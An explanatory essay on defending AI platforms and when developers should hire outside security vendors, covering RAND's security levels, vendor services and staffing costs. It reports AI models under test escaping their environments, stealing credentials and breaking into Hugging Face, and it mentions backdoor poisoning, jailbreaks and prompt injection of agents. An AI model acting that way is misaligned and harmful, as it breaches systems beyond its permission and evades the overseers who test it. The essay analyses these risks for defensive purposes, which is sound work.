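# Hiring security firms to defend AI platforms

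## AI platforms, the attacks on them and the firms that sell defence

An AI developer is a company that trains AI models and offers them to others. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. A developer's AI platform includes its models, the computers that train and run them, and the accounts and services through which customers reach them. A developer can guard all this with its own staff or pay a security vendor, an outside firm that tests, monitors or defends other people's systems. Hardly any developer relies on its own staff alone. RAND (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, studied how to stop the theft of AI models, and even the most basic level of defence in its scheme relies on commercial security products. Developers therefore have to decide how much to buy, from whom, and how much access to give the vendor.

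### What a developer has to protect

A trained model consists of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, which a thief avoids. To run the model, the thief also needs its architecture, which it may be possible to work out from the weights, and computers. RAND in 2024 put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The developer can't monitor the stolen copy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review, warns that a thief could also remove the model's safeguards.

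AI makes this kind of theft harder in one way and easier in another. The largest models fill terabytes, so they take time to copy out, and Anthropic has begun to limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold its weights. But an attacker can also send the public service a great many questions and train a copycat model on the answers, which is called distillation. In *The AI Security Landscape*, a talk from early 2025, Lahav and Nevo said that OpenAI had just accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of doing this.

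The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had already counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, so this finding holds only if leaks don't count as thefts.

Research and training systems also hold know-how that attackers may want to steal. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that a useful research idea can fit in a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Network monitoring software will miss most of that. An intruder may also want to alter the next model. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker, for instance by writing insecure code whenever a trigger phrase appears. They cite work by Anthropic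 researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (roughly, individual weights). Leading models are much larger, so the result is only suggestive for them. A code scanner will not find the bad behaviour, because it is in what the model has learned and not in an altered line of code.

The public service has to stay on the internet for customers to use it. Some attackers want harmful help from the model and look for a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past its safeguards. Others want access to the server that runs it. Lahav and Nevo mention a critical flaw in Meta's Llama Stack software that let outsiders run malicious code on the server that held the weights. An attacker may also just want the service to fail. Banerjee and Aarne worry least about that, because an outage immediately costs the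 developer revenue and so gets attention.

Agents are AI models that take actions through tools such as a command line, a browser or an account. Attackers want an agent's permissions. AI changes this kind of attack a great deal, because an agent acts on the text it reads, so instructions hidden in a web page or an email can redirect it even if the software has no flaw. Kristin Lowery, a security executive at the American firm Optiv, told Alspach (2026), in *Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams*, that many organisations have no reliable inventory of where their agents run, which identities they use or what data they can reach.

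Customer data includes what people type, the files they upload and the answers they get. Thieves want it for the same reasons they want other data, including espionage and extortion. But people paste source code, contracts and private worries into the same chat window, so one set of logs can hold what used to be kept in many separate systems.

Test environments are easy to overlook when securing an AI platform. To learn how dangerous a model could be, developers run it with its safeguards switched off, and they also keep internal versions that will answer anything. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from after April 2026, lists these among the models that most need protection, along with models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. An attacker who gains access to one can use its capabilities without the safeguards. Models under test can also reach outside systems.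 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models under test got into real computer systems after a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment left them connected to the internet.

### Where attacks come from

Criminals and states were attacking software companies long before AI, and they have enough people to do it. RAND cites testimony in which the director of the FBI implied that China has more than 175,000 hackers. AI makes these attackers faster and lets less skilled people join them. Fortune (2026) reported that some analysts saw the cautious, limited release of new models as marketing, but most agreed that models already on sale to the public can carry out sophisticated attacks, sometimes in minutes. Anthropic (2026) reviewed misuse of its own models between December 2025 and August 2026 and judged that attackers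 carrying out whole intrusions faster, more widely and with fewer resources were a larger danger than new exploits. Defenders also have less time to respond. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the interval between the discovery of a vulnerability and a confirmed exploit at 9.7 months in 2022 and 10 hours in 2026. Monthly software updates are too slow for the 2026 interval.

Users who abuse the service have paid accounts and ask for things the developer forbids, so they don't need to break in. The *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the cost of breaking a leading model's safeguards varied more than a hundredfold between models, so someone whom one developer turns away can try another's model. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, which used only common attacks. A conversation may also look innocent on its own even if it is part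 of a suspicious pattern across fifty accounts. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of its safety goals, includes building a system by January 2027 that would investigate such patterns with little or no human help.

The third source is an agent that acts outside its task, whether it belongs to the developer or to somebody else. In *Security*, a conference talk, Thiergart (2025) argued that developers should treat AI models as a new type of insider threat. An example followed in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alspach reports later disclosures about models from Anthropic, Meta and Google. The conditions were unusual, and in some of the tests the developers had deliberately reduced the safeguards. Lowery nonetheless calls the behaviour a "repeatable risk pattern". Her firm sells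 advice on this problem, which gives her an interest in making that claim, but by October there had been enough incidents to support it independently.

Some attacks fit more than one category. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, the password a program uses to call a model. They then used Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable models, outside their assigned work. They were partly intruders and partly abusive users, and they got in through a supplier. They took no model weights or customer data.

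A buyer should still distinguish between the three sources, because each leaves different traces. An intruder has to break into the network and may trigger an alert in the process. An abusive user never touches the internal network, so only someone who reads the conversations will notice the abuse. An agent already has valid credentials, and its logs may look like ordinary work done in the wrong place. A vendor with an excellent record against intruders may have nothing to offer against abusive users or agents.

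### RAND's five security levels

No defence stops every attacker, so it helps to specify which ones it should stop. RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each by the attacker a system should probably withstand. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and scored how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. They assigned each defensive measure to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly carry out the attack the measure is meant to stop. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it, and the role of outside firms changes as the levels rise.

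| Level | Attacker to withstand | What RAND's benchmark says about outside firms |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Buy standard security products, since home-made ones are likely to add flaws |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Commission outside reviews, and check the security of suppliers |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Let an elite outside team attack the system, with access to its design and code |
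| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Use testers who know how intelligence agencies work, and guard against third-party access |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Take software and hardware only from in-house teams or extremely reliable sources |

A developer defending against only the least capable attackers is probably making a mistake if it builds its own security tools, but against the most capable attackers, the products it buys may themselves be a risk. RAND's list of ways to steal model weights includes attacks through the services and equipment a company uses and through vendors with access to its information, so each new supplier gives attackers another way in. RAND also judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that nobody could yet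 reach SL5, its highest security level.

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously slow a top-priority state operation. The levels cover only the theft of model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since built five matching levels for research know-how, but Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent for tampering. A developer at SL3 could also still have a public service that is easy to jailbreak.

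Developers have begun to use the scale to set their own targets. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which ties its security levels to RAND's goals but not to RAND's concrete measures. The policy recommends level 2 for a model that reaches its first threshold for helping with cyber-attacks, and level 4 for one that reaches its first threshold for automating AI research. It adds that the whole field would have to adopt level 4 in the second case. Level 2 looks low for the cyber case, since the policy expects well-resourced states to be interested in such a model.

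Developers' actual security levels are harder to establish, since the estimates come from informed observers and the companies themselves. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, with some much further behind. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, the most recent overall assessment, places leading developers broadly at SL3 with a few SL4 measures, including Anthropic's use of allowlists, which let a computer run only approved programs. It gives Anthropic partial credit for limiting outgoing data, because the company enforces the limit in the network and SL4 calls for hardware enforcement. This is consistent with Anthropic's own account of the more than 100 controls it introduced for its ASL-3 standard (Anthropic's label, separate from RAND's), which are aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. However, the *International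 AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have made no public security commitments.

The best available estimate is that a leading developer could probably hold off a criminal gang but not a determined intelligence service. Work to close this gap has started. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), drafted with developers and government partners, starts with measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and hardware. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that networks cut off from the outside world would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes of its main workflows under extreme security and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. Most of the effort had gone into measuring lost productivity, and Anthropic had not focused on corresponding physical security.

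### The services on sale

Security vendors sell six kinds of help that matter here, and a large vendor will usually sell several of them.

A guardrail is a filter that checks a model's inputs, its outputs or an agent's planned actions, and blocks anything it classifies as harmful. Lakera, a firm founded in Switzerland, sells one that scans for hidden instructions and other hostile text. FAR.AI recommends layering several filters so that one catches what another misses.

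Once an agent is running, the vendor monitors it by collecting telemetry, or records of system activity, and looking for actions that do not fit the agent's purpose. Someone has to find the agents first, and Cloud Security Pros, a small firm in South Carolina, sells this as a service. It identifies which agents a customer is running, sets up their identities and gathers their logs. Its founder, Rocky Giglio, told Alspach that the answer for most companies is "almost too simple, which is good security practice".

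Managed detection and response is broader and older. The vendor's security operations centre is a team that watches the client's computers, accounts and networks around the clock and stops attacks on the client's behalf. CrowdStrike, which also has a deal with OpenAI, is one of the best-known sellers. To stop an attack, the vendor needs the power to lock accounts and isolate machines, which would also be useful to a thief.

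Attack testing means paying people to break in and report how they did it. GuidePoint Security, a firm in Virginia, has an offensive security practice. Outside testers now compete with automated systems for at least some of this work. Anthropic compared its own automated attacker with outsiders who had tried, for rewards, to beat its biological weapons filters. The automated system matched or beat the best human entry in all 24 comparisons, and it took one or two days, while the human contest had taken weeks or months. Anthropic ran and judged the comparison itself. The comparison covered only one kind of filter and did not test whether a machine could deceive staff to gain access.

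Model evaluation measures what a model can do, including how well it can attack systems. Irregular is an evaluation vendor, and its chief executive, Dan Lahav, co-wrote the RAND report on model weights when the firm was called Pattern Labs. Unlike the other services, evaluation shows the buyer how dangerous its product is but does not improve its defences. The vendor may have to handle a very capable model with its safeguards off.

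Incident response specialists help clients during or after a break-in. They work out what the intruder touched, help to remove the intruder and preserve the evidence. Google owns Mandiant, a long-established incident response firm. This matters little to most clients, but a rival AI developer that hired Mandiant would be asking a competitor's subsidiary to look through its systems during an emergency.

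### Defending the developer and defending its customers

All six services come in two versions, which press releases often fail to distinguish. The vendor defends either the developer's own systems (its weights, training computers and staff accounts) or a company that uses the developer's models. If a bank runs agents built on Claude, the bank's vendor can see the bank's logs, cut the agents' permissions and put a filter in front of them, but it cannot see into Anthropic's data centres and does not protect the weights. A vendor working inside Anthropic could help protect the weights, but it could not see the bank's logs or control which customer accounts the bank lets its agents open.

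Most public announcements, and most of what the service firms discuss, concern the second version. The executives Alspach interviewed, from firms including GuidePoint, Optiv and the accounting and consulting firm BDO, all described work for businesses that deploy agents. They argued that a business can no longer assume the developer's built-in safeguards will meet its needs. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint attributed this to differing appetites for risk, saying that developers will not police themselves in the way every organisation would like. This is a reasonable argument for customers to buy protection, but it is not evidence that any of these firms protects a developer. When an announcement names both a developer and a security firm, the best indication of whom the firm protects is whose telemetry it will read.

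Some outsiders work closely with the major AI developers. Anthropic's disclosures mention a third party's test environment, and the company has committed to embedding independent evaluators, with deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. Developers also helped to draft the SL5 standard. But evaluators and standard-setters do not watch for intruders, and none of these arrangements shows which firm, if any, monitors the internal systems of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google around the clock. A developer's silence about this is weak evidence either way, because naming a supplier with access to its systems could help an attacker. Anthropic redacts the public version of its roadmap partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

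## Deciding whether to hire an outside defender

Some security experts advise AI developers to hire specialists, while others advise them to keep defence in-house. A third group thinks no company can do the job alone, so governments, or developers acting together, have to take on part of it. Much of the disagreement arises because the experts have different tasks and attackers in mind.

### Hiring specialists

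Bruce Schneier, an American writer on security, made the classic argument for hiring in *The Case for Outsourcing Security* (2002). He compares security with medicine, where people don't pay a doctor to wait at home with them in case they fall ill, and such a doctor would get less practice than one who sees patients all day. Serious attacks on any one company are also rare, so he describes its own monitoring staff as bored for six weeks and then in a panic for eight hours, and good people leave jobs like that. Keeping one expert on duty around the clock takes at least five employees, whom a monitoring firm can share among many clients. Its staff deal with attacks every day, so they have probably seen any given attack before, and they can use what they learn from one client to protect the others.

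Schneier thought companies should buy expert help, such as monitoring, vulnerability scanning and forensics, but manage their own security. His evidence was that two firms selling security management had failed. Salinas Network Services ran clients' firewalls, and Pilot Network Services hosted clients' computers and ran the security around them. Clients demanded more individual attention than they were willing to pay for, and both firms closed. Two failures are weak evidence, and many companies did not follow his advice. *Will Outsourcing IT Security Lead to a Higher Social Level of Security?*, a later academic study, found that about 53% of the companies it interviewed paid outsiders to install or maintain security systems. Only 28% paid them for monitoring, the service Schneier most wanted companies to buy.

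He also warned that a vendor that both runs and monitors a client's security equipment has a conflict of interest, because it may quietly fix its own mistakes. He advised using a different firm for each job. Schneier had an interest of his own, since his essay lists Counterpane, which sold network monitoring, among the firms offering useful services, and SearchSecurity's interview *Schneier* describes him as Counterpane's founder and chief technology officer.

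After the incidents of July 2026, supporters of outside help could also argue that the people who build a system are badly placed to notice its faults. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson reported for Bloomberg that the break-ins by Claude models under test went back to April. In one of them, Claude stole credentials and a database of production data. Anthropic found the breaches only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack prompted it to audit its 141,006 security tests.

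Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that many people in cybersecurity would see this as "sloppy". He said ordinary security firms also run dangerous tools in isolated test environments and are expected to make sure the isolation works. A firm that made similar mistakes could have faced lawsuits and possibly action by regulators. Jake Williams, a former hacker for the US National Security Agency, called the breaches negligence and pointed out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had detected them at first.

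Martin's comparison is fair, but it concerns how careful a developer should be, and a developer could meet that standard with its own staff. Hiring outsiders would not necessarily have prevented the breaches, since the faulty test environment belonged to a third party. The incidents are better evidence that someone other than the testing team should regularly check the tests.

Many of the people who recommend outside help also sell it. Andrew Morris, who founded the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, called the breaches a "reality check" for developers on how much effort secure systems take. His firm is working on security with a leading AI developer, which Gallagher and colleagues do not name, so he may know more than most commentators. Fred Rica of BDO told Alspach that controls on agents are "still lagging" and that his team spends much of its time helping clients work out what AI they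 have.

Rica was discussing businesses that use AI, and Schneier's argument applies well to them. A hospital with a few dozen agents can't keep a team of agent specialists busy, while a consulting firm sees the same problems at many clients. But someone inside the hospital must still be responsible for each agent. Pez Nikpour of the consulting firm Slalom told Alspach that businesses need to know whom to hold accountable when something goes wrong. A consultant can help find that person but can't take over the responsibility, which is close to what Schneier meant by keeping management in-house.

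The argument is weaker for a leading AI developer. Intelligence services and criminals both want what it has, so its security team is unlikely to be bored. Such a developer can also recruit, as Anthropic has. Jeffrey Ladish, who helped start security work there, said in a 2024 talk, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, that the security team grew from two part-time people in 2022 to a few dozen by February 2024, and that Anthropic planned to double it soon.

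A vendor's experience may also not transfer. There are only a few leading AI developers, so a firm that has defended hundreds of office networks may never have defended a large training system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns that monitoring methods that work in ordinary company networks may be infeasible at the data volumes of AI computing. The vendor knows most about the systems that AI developers have in common with other technology companies, such as laptops, email and staff accounts. Attackers often start there, so this experience is still worth buying.

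### Keeping defence in-house

The best argument for in-house defence is that defenders need to understand the system. Ladish, who now runs Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, said that AI companies understand AI systems best. He also thinks that many of the world's best security engineers already work at American technology companies. He was arguing against leaving defence to government alone, but his point about understanding also applies to outside security firms.

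Suppose an alert shows several terabytes moving between two machines in a training cluster. This could be a thief gathering the weights or a routine backup of a half-trained model. An engineer who works on the cluster may know immediately which it is, while an outside analyst would have to ask. If the analyst isolates the machines to be safe, the developer may lose a lot of expensive computing time. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that this potential loss complicates decisions about containment. The developer can weigh it best because it knows what the interrupted job was worth.

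Developers also have their newest models before anyone else, and can use them to read logs and find flaws. Hugging Face lacked this advantage after OpenAI's agents broke in. According to Gallagher and colleagues, it could not rely on an American model for the forensic analysis and patching, so it used an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run on their own computers, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A vendor could face the same problem during an attack. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by giving vetted security firms early access to their models, but those firms would then depend on a client, or a client's competitor, for their tools.

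The third argument concerns access. RAND's SL5 rule allows only in-house or extremely reliable suppliers, which already excludes most vendors. Some of RAND's experts also thought weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number of people with authorised access, perhaps to a few dozen or fewer. Others thought this unnecessary, impractical or unjustified. If the stricter experts are right, a vendor's rotating shifts would be hard to fit within that limit.

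The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would make remote monitoring harder still. The draft puts the weights in enclaves, small isolated zones that run only code the developer has tested and signed. The enclaves sit inside a network with no outside connections, so a vendor's off-site security operations centre would receive no live telemetry. Anyone entering the most sensitive areas without an escort would need the highest of five private clearance levels and would have to be with a second person. A vendor could station vetted staff on site, but they would then be much like employees, which is how Salinas's clients ended up treating its contractors.

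However, even the strictest developer can't make everything itself. The SL5 draft depends on chipmakers for protections that current AI chips lack. It says Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the computer's main processor for some security functions that the AI chip should control itself, and it tells developers to talk to chip vendors early because such features take years to develop. For links between sites, it requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one supplier's product should not expose the traffic. Software written in-house has also had fewer users than a popular commercial product, so fewer of its flaws have been found. RAND's advice is therefore a good reason to keep vendors away from a small, isolated part of the platform, but not from all of it.

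A company that keeps vendors out still faces risk from its own employees. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

A bigger weakness is that an in-house team may not look hard enough. Anthropic had the logs and the expertise to find its breaches in April. Gregory Allen, who worked on AI strategy at the US Department of Defense, told Gallagher and colleagues that the company "found these hacks because they started looking for them". Commercial pressure makes this worse. IFP, an American think tank, points out that a developer bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model. The executives who set the security budget also know that their company could fall behind if it spends heavily on security and its rivals don't.

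### Public and shared defence

Some attackers may be too strong for any company, even one that hires outside help. The SL5 draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 people working for years, up to $1 billion, and expertise years ahead of public knowledge. Gekker and colleagues estimate that a developer could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years, but that SL5 would take at least five years and the active support of national security agencies.

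Some argue that government has to be involved because it can run classified sites, has counterintelligence services that look for foreign agents, and can investigate people more deeply than an employer can. Ordinary background checks cover criminal records and past jobs, while a government clearance also examines debts, foreign contacts and travel. The difference matters in practice because North Korean operatives have used stolen identities to get remote technology jobs at American companies.

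A company normally tests its defences by paying people to attack them, but Ladish thinks the top state hackers are much better than the best commercial testers. States also do things that are illegal for a testing firm, such as placing a spy on the staff or breaking into a supplier. A developer could therefore pass every test from even the best vendor and still not know whether its defences would stop a state.

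IFP proposes that the United States build highly secure AI data centres, starting with small pilot sites. The government would own the centres and run them with companies, as it does with its national laboratories. Every quarter, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems by exploiting unpublished software flaws, breaking into buildings and deceiving staff. Intelligence agencies would also warn developers about threats. IFP expects the full-scale sites alone to cost tens of billions of dollars.

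This camp also includes people who sell security. *AI Security Priorities* has three authors who work for Irregular, the evaluation vendor, and discloses that several of its recommendations could expand the market for Irregular's services. RAND, which employs other authors, told the peer reviewers about the conflict and asked them to check whether it had affected the results. The priorities came from more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society, who rated a national strategy for deterring AI theft and sabotage as most important, information sharing second and public-private partnerships sixth.

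The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, has done the most visible joint work so far. Contributors to its draft standard include the security chief of OpenAI, a deputy security chief at Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the NSA, though they do not necessarily endorse all of it. The task force hopes that by 2028 or 2029 developers will be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. That is earlier than 2031, the soonest date under Gekker and colleagues' five-year minimum. According to MATS, an AI research training programme, the team is now building mock SL5 data centres with leading developers. The task force has not settled whether private staff vetting can be good enough without government help.

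The American government already offers a different kind of help. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) describes Gold Eagle, a scheme through which AI companies, security firms, banks and utilities share the software flaws that AI models find. Engineers from industry and government then decide which flaws are most urgent and fix them. *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* (Reuters) traces the scheme to an order President Trump gave in June 2026. Gold Eagle may remove flaws from software that AI developers use, but neither account describes it monitoring a developer's network or protecting model weights.

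Governments can also write standards. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which drew on 21 experts, found that no security standard existed specifically for AI data centres. America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has since published a draft analysis with basic recommendations, according to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). NIST (2026) also scheduled talks for a workshop in July on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a government framework for AI data centres. A developer could use such standards to decide what to build or buy, but would still need people to run the defences.

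Companies can cooperate on defence without waiting for the government. In several industries they do this through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which passes warnings about attacks between its members. ExecutiveBiz's *AT&T, Seven Others Establish C2 ISAC Cyber Group* (2026) reports that eight American communications companies founded a new one to overcome blind spots in their individual defences. Gekker and colleagues want an ISAC for AI. They say that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, handles some coordination but has too few members and too little depth on security. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues for an AI threat fusion centre, which would combine threat information from different sources.

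An ISAC would let developers learn from attacks on other companies, which Schneier saw as one of the main benefits of vendors, without letting a vendor into their systems. However, members would have to tell their rivals about embarrassing failures. Gekker and colleagues expect worries about competition law and liability to discourage sharing, so members would also need legal protection. Warnings would help only if the companies receiving them had someone ready to act.

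The best objection to relying on governments as defenders is their own security record. Ladish, who supports government involvement, mentions that hackers have broken into the NSA and the FBI. Chinese state hackers also stole 22 million records from the American government's personnel office, including the forms on which people applying for security clearances list their debts and relationships. Clearances may reduce the risk of spies inside AI companies, but anyone who stole the clearance files could use them to blackmail staff. Ladish also worries about slow bureaucracy, low government pay and the danger of giving a government exclusive control over a very powerful technology.

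Developers also have reason to be careful about letting a government agency work inside their data centres, because the same government can stop them from selling their products. Gold reports that the White House imposed and later lifted an export control ban on Anthropic, and asked OpenAI to limit the release of its latest model. Clear rules about what the agency may see and pass on would help, but they would have to survive changes of administration. For now, a developer can use public warnings and standards, but it can't rely on the government for its daily defence.

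### Four questions for each task

A developer doesn't have to choose one answer for its whole platform. It can ask four questions about each task:

- Does the task gain from seeing many clients? If so, a vendor or an ISAC can learn things that one company can't learn alone.
- Does it need the developer's secrets? Every outsider who learns them is another person whom an attacker could bribe or hack.
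- Must it act within seconds? Nobody has time to phone for permission, so software has to act on authority that the developer gave in advance. This can work with a vendor, but only if the developer trusts it with that authority.
- Must outsiders believe the result? Customers and regulators have good reason to doubt a developer that assesses itself.

After the Hugging Face attack, outside researchers produced a report that was more credible than a purely internal one, but they could not check everything. *AI labs are facing an agent control problem* (Sabin, 2026) reports that three researchers from the non-profits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's premises investigating the attack, then published their own analysis alongside OpenAI's report. They had to go through more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, so they relied heavily on AI agents, including one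 that had taken part in the attack. Ajeya Cotra of METR said they did not believe this agent had deceived them but could not confirm it. They also concentrated on one week in July, although OpenAI had seen signs of trouble as early as May.

The answers to these questions differ across four common tasks. A developer with unusual systems or a weak security team might reasonably disagree with some of the answers.

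| Task | Gains from seeing many clients? | Needs the developer's secrets? | Must act within seconds? | Must outsiders believe the result? | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarding weights | A little | Yes, the most sensitive ones | Yes | Yes, from time to time | In-house, with outside checks |
| Watching for stolen accounts | A lot | Only a few | Often | Rarely | Vendor, with limits on its powers |
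| Attack testing | A lot | Some, for a thorough test | No | Yes | Outside testers, with state help at the highest level |
| Abuse detection | Yes, if developers share | Yes, including customers' conversations | To block, but not to investigate | Sometimes | In-house, with shared warnings |

Guarding model weights requires access to the most secrets and benefits least from a vendor's experience with other clients. It also requires a fast response, but the developer can build that into the equipment. The SL5 draft calls for a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave, which should hold back a thief even if every other defence fails and nobody is watching. Outsiders can inspect the limit without permanent access to the weights.

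Vendors are best suited to watching for stolen accounts, because the same attackers use the same tricks on many companies. Ladish describes Lapsus$, a hacking group that tricked its way into Nvidia and took the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees. It also hacked Microsoft and Okta, which manages logins for other companies. A vendor that had seen one of these attacks would have had a better chance of recognising the next. The vendor would need permission to lock suspicious accounts immediately and access to login records, which reveal something about who works on what. It would not need the weights or research code.

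An outside attack tester brings methods that have worked elsewhere and has less reason to go easy on the system. Testers need some knowledge of the design to be thorough, but the developer can supervise them and end their access when they finish. Anthropic's comparison suggested that automated attackers may take over much of the technical work, but a developer that runs its own automated test still has to persuade other people to trust the result. Schneier's warning about conflicts of interest applies here too, since a tester that also sells monitoring can profit from alarming findings. A developer worried about the most capable states will also need testers from government.

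Whether to outsource abuse detection is a harder decision. Because abusers can move between developers, a defender that saw all the leading services could spot patterns that each developer misses. But competing developers would all have to let that vendor read their customers' conversations. The vendor would also need to know how the filters work, which would help abusers if it leaked. A developer can use bought filters to block obvious abuse within seconds and have its own staff spend longer investigating suspicious groups of accounts. Its staff can also warn other developers without sharing whole conversations.

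## What in-house and outside defence cost

Watching for stolen accounts is a good task to price because it suits vendors best. Most of the cost is staff, whom a company has to pay whether or not anyone attacks.

### The price of a seat that is never empty

Keeping one seat in a security operations centre filled around the clock means covering 168 hours a week. Someone on a 40-hour week who spends six weeks a year on holiday, off sick or in training works about 35.4 hours a week on average, so each seat takes 168 ÷ 35.4, or about 4.75 people. This fits Schneier's minimum of five. A person on duty alone can't investigate one alert and watch for the next, so a developer may want two seats, which would take about ten people.

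The prices in this example are made up but plausible. If each person costs $300,000 a year, including benefits and equipment, the in-house team of ten costs $3.0 million. If a vendor charges $1.2 million for the same cover, and the developer keeps three people of its own to act on the vendor's alerts, the total is $2.1 million, a saving of $0.9 million.

An outside vendor can charge less than an in-house team would cost because most of the cost is fixed and, as Schneier pointed out, the vendor can share its analysts among many clients. Ten analysts cost the same whether they get five alerts a night or fifty, and a company with half as many computers still needs a full night shift.

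A small organisation may need only a fraction of one security position staffed around the clock. *Baseline for Security Operations*, guidance from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC), estimates that an organisation with 50 to 200 staff needs about 200 hours of outside work a year, with 120 spent sorting through incidents and 80 improving detection. A position staffed around the clock provides 8,760 hours a year, enough for more than forty such organisations if their incidents came at even intervals.

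The same guidance prices those 200 hours at A$40,000 or more, or about A$200 an hour for basic analysts. At that rate, keeping two analysts on duty around the clock for a year would cost A$3.5 million (more than US$2 million at recent exchange rates). The saving therefore comes from sharing analysts, and a developer with enough alerts to keep two of them busy all night may save little.

Official pay figures also make the saving look smaller. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Information Security Analysts*, the median American analyst earned $129,180 in May 2025. The median in the information industry was $138,650, and the top tenth earned more than $199,850. These figures cover only wages, so the table assumes that benefits, payroll taxes and equipment add another 50%. It keeps the vendor's fee at $1.2 million because vendors rarely publish prices for large contracts. The last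 two columns show how far the vendor could raise the yearly probability of a breach before the saving disappeared.

| Yearly cost per person | Ten in-house staff | Vendor plus three staff | Saving | Break-even if a breach costs $300M | Break-even if a breach costs $50M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 (original assumption, about the top-tenth wage plus half) | $3.0M | $2.1M | $0.9M | 0.3 points | 1.8 points |
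| $208,000 (information industry median plus half) | $2.08M | $1.82M | $0.26M | 0.09 points | 0.5 points |
| $194,000 (median for all analysts plus half) | $1.94M | $1.78M | $0.16M | 0.05 points | 0.3 points |

The vendor replaces seven people in this example, so it saves money only if they would have cost more than about $171,000 each. Leading AI developers compete for the best engineers and probably pay at least the top-tenth wage, so the first row is the most realistic for them. A smaller company that pays ordinary wages would need to compare the fee carefully with the cost of its own staff.

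Keeping only three people may also be too optimistic. Even if their shifts never overlapped, they would cover about 106 of the week's 168 hours. For the rest, the developer must either let the vendor act alone or wake somebody up. To have one of its own people on duty at all times, the developer needs five, which cuts the saving in the first row from $0.9 million to $0.3 million and makes the vendor the more expensive choice in the other two rows.

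WA SOC suggests that larger organisations start with two full-time analysts and add one for every 1,000 to 2,000 staff. But its figures account for oversight by the state's own centre. Headcount is also a poor guide to an AI developer's needs, because a training cluster can produce enormous amounts of telemetry with very few people working on it.

### How a small extra risk cancels the saving

An attacker who breaks into the vendor may be able to use the vendor's access to the developer. If a breach would cost the developer $300 million, an increase of 0.3 percentage points in its yearly probability adds $0.9 million to the expected loss, which cancels the whole saving in the first row. This break-even increase is the saving divided by the cost of a breach.

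A vendor can add 0.3 points without being unusually careless. Suppose a vendor has a 3% chance each year of a serious break-in, and one in ten such break-ins gives the intruder a way into the developer's most valuable systems. The added risk is then 0.3% a year. No developer could measure this from its own history, since it means about one additional breach every 333 years.

If the vendor's experience with other clients instead lowers the probability of a breach by 0.3 percentage points overall, the benefit of hiring it doubles to $1.8 million. A developer should therefore spend more time on how the vendor will change its risk than on negotiating the fee. The developer can also limit the possible loss by restricting the vendor's access. A vendor that sees only login records and can lock only staff laptops may belong in the $50 million column, where it would have to raise the probability of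 a breach by 1.8 percentage points to cancel the saving.

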